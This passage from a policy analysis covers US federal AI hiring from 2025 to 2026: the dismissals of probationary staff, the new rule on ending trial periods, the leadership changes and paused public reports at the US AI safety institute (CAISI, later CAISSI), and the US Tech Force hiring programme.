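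18F was a GSA team of engineers and designers that helped other agencies build digital services. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran GSA's technology arm, announced its closure in an email at 1:01 on a Saturday morning and called the team "non-critical", according to Accounting Today's *Trump shutters Obama-era tech office*. GSA used a reduction in force, the formal procedure for abolishing posts, so even staff who had long finished their probation lost their jobs.

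### Why new recruits were easy to dismiss

OPM controlled the dismissal of probationary staff, although the employees worked for other agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how this worked:

1. OPM gave agencies four days to list everyone on a probationary or trial period, and later required updates as often as daily.
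2. An agency that wanted to keep someone had to explain why. OPM made exceptions for the best performers in "mission critical" jobs and for some whole offices.
3. OPM gave agencies a template letter telling each employee that the decision was "based on your performance". It added that the employee need not have had a poor rating before.
4. OPM told agencies to finish by 13 February, then gave them until 17 February.

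Agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board had to write to OPM twice to keep the board's 20 probationary employees, 19 of whom were working on investigations of two air crashes and a bridge collapse. To keep a new AI specialist, a manager would have had to show within days that the specialist's project, which might still be a pilot, was as critical as those investigations.

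Suppose a data scientist had joined a department on 1 July 2024. Their position on 13 February 2025 would have depended on the type of appointment:

| Appointment | Probation or trial ends | Time left on 13 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent post in the competitive service, through direct hire | 30 June 2025 | 4½ months |
| Excepted service, with a two-year trial period | 30 June 2026 | 16½ months |
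| Two-year term with a one-year trial period | 30 June 2025 | 4½ months, but the job itself ends in June 2026 |

In all three cases, the agency could have dismissed this person quickly, but not a colleague who had done the same work for three years in a permanent post. For the recruit on a two-year term, the agency could also simply let the job expire.

The flexible hiring rules were only partly to blame. Direct-hire authority did not lengthen probation, since other new recruits to permanent competitive posts also serve a year. But OPM had granted the surge's authority on 29 December 2023, so anyone who used it to join after mid-February 2024 could not have completed a year by the February 2025 deadline, unless earlier federal service counted. Excepted appointments did make people easier to remove. The surge was less than 16 months old, so nobody it had brought into government could have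 finished a two-year trial period.

Brookings found that nearly a third of federal adverts for AI jobs used faster hiring routes, compared with 17% of adverts for other technical jobs, and that at least a quarter of the AI adverts since 2016 had appeared in 2024 or later. It could not determine how many recruits the government had lost simply because they were easier to remove.

### Reinstatement on paper

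On 13 March, Judge William Alsup in California ordered six departments to take back the probationary employees they had dismissed. A judge in Maryland gave 18 agencies, including GSA and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, until 17 March to do the same. Government Executive's *The Trump administration is taking steps to comply with court orders* (2025) reported that GSA withdrew its dismissals of probationary employees but put them on paid leave. FedScoop reported that at least one 18F employee learned that GSA had withdrawn their dismissal, then lost the job again when the office closed.

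The reinstatements did not last. The Supreme Court paused Alsup's order, which covered about 16,000 people according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). In September, an appeals court found that the states that brought the Maryland case had no standing to sue.

In his final ruling on 12 September, Alsup found that OPM had unlawfully directed the firings and that the termination letters gave a false reason. He rejected the government's argument that agencies had made their own decisions. He did not order the government to take anyone back. He expected the Supreme Court to overrule him, and wrote that the employees had "moved on with their lives and found new jobs", according to Michigan Public's *A judge ruled their firings were illegal* (2025). He ordered agencies to tell the employees in writing that they had not been fired for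 poor performance or misconduct (LaborPress' *Judge Rules Mass Termination of Probationary Federal Workers Illegal*). This could help a researcher who later applies for another government job, but it came after seven months, a long wait for anyone with an offer from a technology company.

The government appealed, and other cases are continuing. Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Petitioners* (2026), written for dismissed staff at the Homeland Security and Interior departments, argues that the mass dismissals were really reductions in force. If so, agencies would have had to favour veterans and long-serving employees when choosing whom to keep. Most AI recruits would have done badly under those rules too, though they would have had better rights to notice and appeal.

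### How many surge recruits left?

The best-known estimate comes from Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 AI experts for the Biden administration. In April 2025, she told TIME's Bennett that about 10% of them, which would be about 25 people, were still in the government (*Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). Several other former officials said that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the experts.

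Quirarte knew the recruits well, but she resigned after 23 days under Trump, just before the mass dismissals, so she must have relied partly on what others told her. Her estimate also looks too low against figures for the US Digital Corps, which hired 70 people for two-year terms in 2024 and had 71 graduates in the summer of 2026. If the surge's total of 250 included the 2024 class, as the task force's earlier counts suggest, and nearly all of that class stayed, the corps alone kept about 28% of the recruits. If 10% of the other 180 also stayed, about 35% of the total remained.

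Both figures could be roughly right for their dates. GSA's dismissals in early 2025 may have included Digital Corps fellows who later returned, and Quirarte may have counted people on paid leave as gone. The fellows were also the surge's most junior recruits, and the share of experienced AI specialists who stayed may have been much closer to 10%.

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme also survived. According to GSA, its AI class of 2024 had 11 members, but it is unclear how many stayed for the optional second year, or how many of the others wanted to. By contrast, Trump abolished the Presidential Management Fellows, a much older programme for future government leaders in all fields. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 agencies had dismissed hundreds of its fellows or put them on leave.

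Less is known about the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, which had planned to hire 50 people. It grew to more than 30 but had effectively ceased to exist as a central team by early 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's blog post *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* (2024). Many members appear to have moved to other teams in the department, so the government may have kept much of their expertise. The post relies on unnamed reports, so it is weak evidence.

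### Dismissals and resignations

Across the government, far more technologists resigned or retired than lost their jobs in layoffs. Defense One's *After pushing thousands of federal tech workers to leave last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 people left federal technology jobs between 20 January and the end of 2025, only about 450 of them because of layoffs. Agencies hired few replacements, so the net loss was 17,228.

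Probationary staff were also more likely to resign than to be fired. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) examined 11 agencies with health or safety missions and found that 19% of their probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15% of all employees. Only about 18% of these departures were involuntary, so roughly one probationary employee in 30 was dismissed or laid off. The gap was wider in some places, such as the Commerce Department, whose AI institute also lost people. There, 28% of probationary employees left, compared with 21% of all staff.

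These figures seem inconsistent with the 25,406 dismissals in early 2025. In December 2025, TribLive reported that only about 7,000 probationary employees had been forced out. The reinstatements probably explain much of the difference, since some people returned permanently and others may have resigned after they came back.

GAO's averages probably understate the losses among the surge's recruits. They exclude GSA and the White House, where several of the surge's technology programmes were based, and include newly promoted managers as probationary staff. GSA's technology arm, which included 18F and both surviving fellowships, lost 67% of its staff between January and late 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order* (2025).

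Many people who left told Defense One that they had not really gone voluntarily, because they faced a toxic workplace or the threat of a layoff if they refused the resignation offer. The official figures are good evidence of how departures were recorded, but they don't show whether people would have stayed under another president, or how many AI specialists left because an agency let their term expire.

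### Efficiency and lost expertise

The administration argued that the federal workforce should be no larger than necessary and that voters had given Trump a mandate to cut waste. It did not see a smaller workforce as a retreat from AI. On 3 April 2025, Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, told agencies to recruit people with "demonstrated operational experience in designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". The surge had also counted lawyers, recruiters and policy staff as AI hires, so a new administration could reasonably want a different mix.

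But OPM had chosen whom to dismiss mainly by how recently they had joined, not by whether they could build AI systems. Vought's instructions came only seven weeks after the first deadline for dismissals. Deirdre Mulligan, who had directed the White House's AI initiative office under Biden, told Bennett that the cuts had stripped the government of talent and would make others hesitate to join. Scott Kupor, Trump's OPM director, has said that the turmoil "unequivocally" did not hurt recruitment, and that shortages of technical skills long predated Trump.

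The savings from losing the surge's recruits were small by federal standards. If 225 of them left and each had cost $170,000 a year, NIST's estimate for its new AI staff, the government would save about $38 million a year. It would save less if it hired contractors to do the same work. Deferred resignation also delayed the savings, because someone on $150,000 who stopped work at the end of February still received about $87,500 over the next seven months.

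The evidence of poor planning is better than the evidence of savings. GSA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the agency made widespread cuts before it had effective plans for reorganising. Shedd told the inspector general that his technology arm had made the most aggressive cuts, partly because of its small size and its political leadership. In December 2025, after a court ruling, GSA dropped plans to lay off more of its technologists. One employee pointed out that the threatened teams had "the exact skill sets the administration is now trying to recruit".

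Federal agencies kept using AI. Brookings counted more than 3,600 reported uses in 2025, up 69% in a year, although clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the rise. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, said in January 2026 that there had been no major system disruptions "across the board". However, Defense One reported that staff losses had stalled work on a disease-tracking system and slowed the modernisation of tax systems.

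The hiring figures support the critics. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to Brookings' April 2026 report. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but the drop is too large to fit well with the government simply replacing one group of AI specialists with another.

### A new test at the end of probation

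Before April 2025, new federal employees kept their jobs after probation unless the agency dismissed them first. Trump reversed this default in an executive order, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (Federal Register, 2025). Employment now ends on the last day of a probationary or trial period unless the agency certifies, in the 30 days before, that keeping the person "advances the public interest".

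The employee has to make the case for staying. The agency can consider the employee's performance and conduct, its own needs, its goals or those of the wider government, and efficiency. It has sole discretion, so it can let a good researcher go because its priorities have changed.

The argument for the rule is reasonable and predates the Trump administration. In 2005, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, recommended that probationary employees not gain tenure just because their agency had done nothing. Managers often avoid difficult decisions, which let poor employees stay under the old rule, and a deadline forces them to decide. But under the new rule, a good employee loses their job if the agency does nothing.

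The data scientist who joined through direct hire on 1 July 2024 would not have faced the test, because their probation ended three weeks before the test took effect on 23 July 2025. If they had been on a two-year trial period instead, they would have needed certification in June 2026. If their agency had forgotten to certify them, they would have lost the job on 30 June, and the agency would have had 30 days to ask OPM to reinstate them.

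OPM's *Updated Guidance on President Trump's Executive Order Strengthening Probationary Periods* (Hinton, 2025) says that the immediate supervisor's own manager, or someone more senior, should decide whether to keep a probationary employee. This person should ideally be a political appointee or senior executive, and should ask for the supervisor's views before deciding. The person judging an AI researcher's value may therefore not understand the researcher's work. The arrangement could also make testers more cautious about publishing results that would embarrass the administration.

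Since 2 September 2026, OPM, rather than the Merit Systems Protection Board, has handled appeals from employees dismissed during probationary or trial periods, according to OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*. OPM argued that this would be more efficient, but it had directed the dismissals that Alsup found unlawful. Employees can appeal only by alleging discrimination over party politics or marital status, or a failure to follow the procedure for dismissals based on something that happened before they joined. Jonathan Kamens, an engineer at the former Digital Service, believed he had lost his job for endorsing Kamala Harris, which is the kind of complaint OPM can now hear. But most people on excepted appointments cannot appeal to OPM.

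The rule also affects frontier AI hiring. In its February 2026 advert for the US institute, NIST warned that recruits might have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they would lose their jobs unless they received written certification. The appointment could otherwise last up to four years. A researcher who left a frontier lab for it would take a large pay cut for a job that could end after 12 months, even if nobody had found fault with their work.

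## What became of the US AI Safety Institute?

In early 2025, the US institute looked likely to close. Biden had created it, no law protected it, and most of its staff were on probation. It survived, and by December it was recruiting again. Then it lost two directors in four months, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, and by the end of September 2026 none of its teams was hiring.

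| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly announces that she is leaving as director |
| 19 February 2025 | Reporters learn of plans to dismiss up to 500 people at NIST |
| June 2025 | Howard Lutnick turns the institute into CAISI |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 19 December 2025 | CAISI calls for experts |
| April 2026 | The Commerce Department chooses Collin Burns as director, then replaces him with Chris Fall |
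| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to pause its public reports |
| 20 July 2026 | Fall resigns and Arvind Raman becomes acting director |
| By 30 September 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to take three of its senior officials |

### The cuts that did not close it

When Kelly left, NIST had no permanent director. Laurie Locascio had stepped down at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 people at NIST, mainly those on probation. That was about one in seven NIST employees, but it could have included most of the AI Safety Institute's staff. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for anyway".

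Advocacy groups objected that the savings would be trivial and that the cuts would help China. Lutnick, whom the Senate confirmed as commerce secretary on the day of the reports, also had reason to keep the institute, because he would need AI experts to carry out his own plans. At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, he had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted a light-touch approach to AI, in which the government sets standards that the rest of the world chooses to follow.

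It is unclear how many people the institute lost that spring, but it kept at least one of its best-known recruits, Paul Christiano. He had joined only about ten months before the reports, so he was probably still on probation, but he remained head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

NIST's staff faced another threat in October 2025, when the administration laid off employees at NIST, the patent office and the export control bureau during a government shutdown. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs. People close to the Commerce Department warned in Axios' *Scoop: Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025) that losing experienced staff would make it hard to carry out Trump's orders on AI.

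### A new name and 17 tasks

When Lutnick announced the change to CAISI, he complained in a Commerce Department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had never been a regulator, and much of its work stayed the same. It still made voluntary agreements with companies and tested their models for dangerous abilities. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the new centre would stay inside NIST and be the industry's main point of contact with the government.

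The larger change was a new emphasis on competition with China. The AI Action Plan recommended more than 90 actions, over 25 of which named NIST, according to NIST (2026). CAISI received 17 tasks, including evaluating American and foreign models for national security risks and studying whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to AI risks. As in Britain, researchers who wanted to work on AI's social harms now had less reason to apply, and cybersecurity researchers had more.

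The plan also tasked the Commerce Department with recruiting leading AI researchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Five months earlier, the administration had reportedly been preparing to dismiss many of NIST's newest employees.

### How CAISI recruited

In its December 2025 call for experts, CAISI asked people to register their interest through a short online form. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity, structural biologists, and scientists who knew how to test measurements for validity. It described itself as "a startup within government", much as the British Taskforce had in 2023.

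It then advertised for Members of Technical Staff, a title that Anthropic also uses for its researchers. This was an improvement on "IT specialist", the federal title that Michael Boyce of the AI Corps had mocked. But the job was still officially an IT post, so applicants had to have IT-related experience showing attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Unpaid work counted towards this experience, but a degree did not.

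NIST used direct-hire authority for the February 2026 advert, on the grounds that it had a severe shortage of candidates. The process worked as follows:

1. Applicants sent a résumé of at most two pages. NIST would ignore anything after the second page.
2. They answered questions about their technical qualifications. They could also answer four essay questions, which NIST did not score, and had to certify that they had not used a chatbot or a consultant.
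3. Human resources staff checked whether each applicant met the minimum requirements.
4. Everyone who did went to the official making the choice, without a rating or ranking.

Federal employees laid off in a reduction in force could still get priority, but only if they scored at least 85 in a separate assessment.

This procedure gives a manager much more freedom than an open competition in Britain. A manager who recognises a name on the list can look up the person's papers and hire them, which Peter Wallich complained was difficult under the UK institute's name-blind process. The freedom is only useful if the manager knows the field, because two pages leave little room for publications and the minimum requirements exclude few people. NIST's advert did not set out the coding tests and research interviews that the UK institute uses, though managers may have added their own.

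CAISI's staff must be US citizens and normally work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office lets an engineer join from a frontier lab without moving. NIST can extend an appointment to as long as four years without another competition, but under the new rule on trial periods, a recruit may need written certification to stay beyond the first year.

The recruitment drive seems to have gone more slowly than NIST wanted. In March 2026, NIST asked its advisory committee how it could "accelerate partnerships and recruitment of talented AI researchers". By 30 September, none of the six teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was hiring. The teams covered agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. NIST gave no reason, but the teams may have filled their posts, run out of money or been waiting for a new director.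 The main opening left was a research associateship with the applied systems team. The National Academies runs the associateship, which takes applications in February and August.

### How many people work there?

NIST does not appear to publish a headcount for the institute. The best available evidence is Transformer's July 2026 article, which put the UK institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's. CAISI had at most about 80 people if that comparison counted all of the UK institute's staff, around 250 people, or closer to 30 if it counted only the 100 or so technical staff.

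The budget makes the higher figure unlikely. Transformer reported that CAISI had about $15 million for the year, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. At NIST's earlier estimate of $170,000 for each new AI employee, 80 people would cost $13.6 million, leaving $1.4 million for computing, contractors and everything else. A staff of several dozen is more plausible. That is also the rough estimate for the end of 2024, so the institute may be no larger than it was under Biden, even though it has more tasks.

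The institute has also lost people. In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), called it "tiny" and mentioned departures but did not say how many.

### Collin Burns's few days

The Commerce Department chose Burns as the institute's director in April 2026 and replaced him within days. He would have been its first director from a frontier lab. He had worked at OpenAI and had been a member of technical staff at Anthropic since December 2024.

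The department gave little explanation. An official told The Daily Signal that it had decided to move in a different direction and thanked Burns for being willing to serve. People familiar with the matter said Burns had not yet finished joining.

The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Transformer also wrote that the White House had intervened four days into Burns's tenure, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk, and the two sides were fighting in court.

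The Post's explanation fits the timing, and the Commerce Department did not offer another. It is odd that the White House could have missed Burns's last job, which was on his LinkedIn profile, but the department may have known and not told the president's staff. A worry about Burns's financial ties to Anthropic would have been a better reason to reconsider, since the institute tests Anthropic's models, but the department's statement did not mention one.

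### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall was a safer political choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent more than three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Just before his appointment, he was an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, according to Bennet. He had long experience managing scientists, but his main jobs had not been in machine learning.

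Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, Quartz (2026) reported. A department official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but the department had not said so in April, when it announced Fall as the "next Director" and said he would bring the leadership needed for America to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. He left about six weeks after officials told the institute to pause its public reports, though no public evidence connects the two events.

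Raman, the director of NIST, took over as the institute's acting director while continuing to run NIST. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University and a professor of mechanical engineering, and NIST was his first federal job, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). He had been sworn in as NIST director on 30 June, about 18 months after Locascio left, and took on the institute just three weeks later.

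The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Almost 16 weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the institute still didn't have one. Senior researchers considering a job there could not know who would set their priorities.

### The end of most published assessments

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government voluntary access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. He also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

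A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would continue to test models and share its findings within the government. Some officials thought the order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump's AI policy involved many government agencies.

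There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help an attacker do the same. Testers can leave out such details and still publish the model's overall performance, so the risk doesn't justify withholding every report. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supported the NSA's role, made a similar distinction in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that CAISI's work helped other researchers and warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

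The pause was not complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the Journal's report. The restrictions may therefore have fallen mainly on reports about American models. In May, the Commerce Department had also removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered content manipulation, and blamed the administration for "unpredictable leadership" (Khanna, 2026).

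### Reporting to the White House

The institute was most recently renamed after Trump's September order to use the term "Super Intelligence". Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The institute stayed in NIST under its new name, but its leadership was already moving elsewhere.

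On 12 October, the news site The Information reported that three senior officials would move from CAISSI to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Reuters repeated the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the institute about six months earlier. That was around the time Burns was removed. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration made AI decisions.

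In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's careers page still described the institute as reporting directly to NIST's director. Both press accounts rely on anonymous sources, but one source was a White House official explaining the move, so the broad story is probably right. It is less clear how much the arrangement has changed the staff's daily work.

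Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped the work would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The danger seems real, because officials could already stop the institute from publishing when it reported to NIST. If a White House aide asked for a milder conclusion before a report was published, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

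Supporters of the change argue that the institute could gain prominence and perhaps money. It did lack influence. Transformer described how the government used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The institute seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and business leaders. Johnson was more favorable in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, writing that the White House had made the institute one of its main ways to judge which models were a real leap in ability. Even if Johnson was right, good test results are of little use when decision-makers can ignore them.

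The argument about money is less convincing. In June, NIST (2026) proposed increasing the institute's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, but that was months before the reported move, and Congress would have to approve the increase. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would allow up to $20 million and establish the institute in law, which neither Biden nor Trump secured. In November, the Associated Press still put its allocation at $10 million a year.

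The institute could gain influence but lose independence. Its findings might reach the president's advisers within hours but never be made public. Taking three senior people from a staff of several dozen would also leave fewer experienced people to run the tests, unless the institute could replace them.

### Should a researcher take the job?

If the institute starts hiring again, whether a researcher should join will depend on what they want from it. A cybersecurity specialist who wants to influence government decisions might welcome the link to the White House. They should ask who reads the reports and whether past findings have changed a decision. If the decisions depend on the classified tests, they should also ask whether the institute's staff can take part in those tests.

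An academic who expects to return to a university has more to lose, because after two years of excellent work at the institute they might have nothing to show a hiring committee. The UK institute can hire Americans for technical posts and advertises freedom to publish, while METR does similar testing and pays more. The US institute could make its offer more attractive by agreeing in advance what its researchers may publish, who will review their papers, and how quickly.

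Both kinds of researcher would face the test at the end of the trial period. The test matters more if the officials who apply it answer to the White House, because a researcher who found a serious flaw in a model the president had praised would need those officials' approval to keep the job. A permanent director and a law establishing the institute would offer some protection, though neither would remove the trial period.

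Recruits from Anthropic should be especially cautious. The institute needs people who have worked on frontier models, and Burns was one of them. If the Post's account is right, he lost the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and technical skill would not reduce that risk for others. Before resigning from a lab, a recruit would be wise to find out whether both the Commerce Department and the White House have approved the appointment.

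## Does the US Tech Force replace the talent surge?

The US Tech Force is the Trump administration's main programme for hiring technologists. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced it in December 2025, 11 months after Trump ended the talent surge. By November 2026, about 500 recruits were working in federal agencies, twice as many as officials said the surge hired in its first year. But the Tech Force mainly recruits early-career engineers to modernise government computer systems, and it has replaced only a small fraction of the technologists who left in 2025.

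### How the programme works

OPM wants to recruit about 1,000 people a year, most for two-year terms. *Making Government Cool Again* (Kupor, 2025), by OPM's director, gives examples of what they would do, such as replacing decades-old software at the tax and social security agencies and building tools to reform Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. OPM expected them to work in most of the big departments, including State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

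OPM screens the candidates, but agencies choose whom to hire:

1. Applicants take a technical assessment run by an outside organisation.
2. OPM reviews their résumés and interviews them.
3. OPM puts those who pass on a list shared by the participating agencies.
4. An agency can interview them again before making an offer. It pays their salaries and sets their projects.

The Tech Force screens applicants more strictly than the surge's pooled recruitment of data scientists did, because applicants now have to pass a test that can expose exaggerated programming skills.

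Technology companies are also formal partners in the Tech Force. Nine joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 37, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They offer training, nominate employees to spend a year or two in government on unpaid leave, and have promised to consider, but not necessarily hire, people who finish the programme. The partners include OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google's public-sector business. Anthropic was not among the original partners or the nine that joined in June.

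Nextgov/FCW reported in March that OPM wanted more than 100 managers from these companies to lead the younger recruits. As of June, OPM had only just taken on the first person from a partner company.

### How many people have joined

Most of the large numbers OPM has published for the Tech Force count people who were interested or eligible, not people at work.

| Date | What OPM counted | People |
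|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Target for the first cohort | 1,000 |
| Early 2026 | Expressions of interest | 35,000 |
| March 2026 | Applications | Just under 10,000 |
| May 2026 | Hired | About 200 |
| May 2026 | Started work | 10 |
| 2 June 2026 | Candidates available to agencies | 911 |
| June 2026 | Started work | About 60 |
| 17 November 2026 | Started work | About 500 |

Kupor had originally aimed to hire all 1,000 by the end of March, according to Federal News Network. Its *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) reported that OPM issued its first two lists of candidates only that month. Kupor gave the November figure at a conference, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). He said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

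Hiring did speed up, with about 440 people starting work between June and mid-November, or nearly 90 a month. At that rate, the Tech Force would reach 1,000 people in about May 2027, more than a year late.

OPM may have had too few candidates to meet its target of 1,000 hires. The table's figure of 911 people comes from *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a memo urging agencies to hire them. The candidates were 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts, all for jobs in the Washington area. If agencies had already taken another 200 people off the lists, OPM had found about 1,100 in total, and agencies would have had to hire nine in ten of them to meet the target.

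Agencies are rarely that eager to hire. In the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which Trump abolished in 2025, OPM also chose finalists whom agencies were free to ignore. About half of them never got a federal job, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by LawAI, a legal research institute that broadly supports the new programme. At that rate, about 550 of the Tech Force's 1,100 candidates would get jobs, close to the number at work in November, though OPM may have added more candidates since June.

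Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, also complained that recruits took a long time to start after an agency chose them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approvals for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave over the post, which probably discouraged other managers from describing their problems publicly.

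Kupor did not say which agencies the 500 people worked for, and some may not be in civilian agencies. In July, OPM and the Pentagon launched War Force to recruit hundreds of engineers, according to *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). OPM's August guidance, quoted by CDO Magazine, treats War Force and a similar scheme for NASA as extensions of the Tech Force, so the 500 may include their recruits.

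### The cybersecurity route

OPM opened a Tech Force cybersecurity role in April 2026, while it was still hiring for the first cohort (Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026)). Trump made cybersecurity hiring a priority in his executive order of 2 June, which also asked companies for early access to frontier models. The order gave OPM 60 days to expand how it hired and placed these specialists (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

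The order was a response to AI models that had become good at finding security flaws, but the job is fairly conventional. One example in the USAJOBS advert is advising an agency on security controls for its computer systems. The order assigned none of its model-testing work to the Tech Force.

It is unclear how many cybersecurity specialists have joined. None were on the lists of Tech Force candidates that OPM sent to agencies on the day Trump signed the order, and Kupor's November total did not count them separately.

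### How it differs from the talent surge

| | Talent surge | Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Direct hire, excepted-service appointments and ordinary competition | Schedule A, part of the excepted service |
| Seniority | From junior specialists to senior advisers | Mostly early-career, with some managers from companies |
| Term | Permanent, or a fixed term of up to 4 years in many cases | Usually 2 years |
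| Who selects | Agencies, mostly through their own adverts | OPM screens and agencies choose |
| Role of companies | No formal role | Train recruits, lend managers and consider alumni for jobs |
| Protection against dismissal | Strong for permanent staff who finished probation | Weak, and the job ends anyway |
| Result after about a year | Over 250 hired | About 500 at work |

The two totals are not quite comparable because the surge's included lawyers and recruiters from across the government, while the Tech Force's covers a single programme. The Tech Force has therefore probably brought in many more engineers than the surge.

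An ordinary hiring competition takes about 100 days on average, according to LawAI. Schedule A lets agencies skip the rating and ranking, but Tech Force hiring has still been slow. Applications for the first round closed on 2 February, and about 60 people had started by June, so nearly everyone hired from that round waited more than four months. Security clearance alone can take two to six months. Schedule A also gives managers less freedom from veterans' preference than direct-hire authority does, which may explain Waterman's complaint.

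The "early-career" label is slightly misleading. All the jobs on the June lists were at grade 14, five grades above the US Digital Corps' starting point. A Tech Force engineer in their twenties can earn as much as an official who took 15 years to reach that grade. This makes Tech Force offers more competitive with those of private employers, but it may annoy the colleagues who train the new engineers.

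Recruits have little job security, since someone hired for two years in the excepted service could spend the whole term in a trial period. The next president would not need to dismiss the first recruits, because anyone who had started a two-year term by November 2026 will finish by November 2028, two months before the inauguration.

### Could it staff a model-testing team?

The Tech Force could supply some of the engineers for a team that tests frontier models, but few of the scientists. Its main roles are in software, data, cybersecurity and project management. LawAI noted that the programme seemed to focus on modernising old systems and did not list evaluating AI models among its projects. LawAI suggested adding evaluations, partly because they would attract good candidates who could not easily get similar experience elsewhere.

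Suppose the US institute wanted four research scientists and six engineers. The Commerce Department takes part in the Tech Force, so the institute could look for the engineers among the 431 on OPM's June list. A good software engineer can do much of a research engineer's work, even if they have never trained a large model. But the institute would have to find the scientists itself, because no Tech Force list covers people who design experiments on frontier models. OPM's technical assessment is also unlikely to show whether someone can choose a promising research question.

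People on leave from frontier labs would know more about the models, but would have to stay out of any test that affected their own company. The programme does not seem designed for them. According to the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), OPM described the typical recruit from a company as young and relatively inexperienced, and said these recruits would not hold policymaking posts.

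The institute would also gain little in pay or hiring powers, because it can already use direct hire and its salaries are similar to the Tech Force's. The main benefit would be a list of prescreened engineers, which could save its small staff a lot of time.

### Replacing people who had just left

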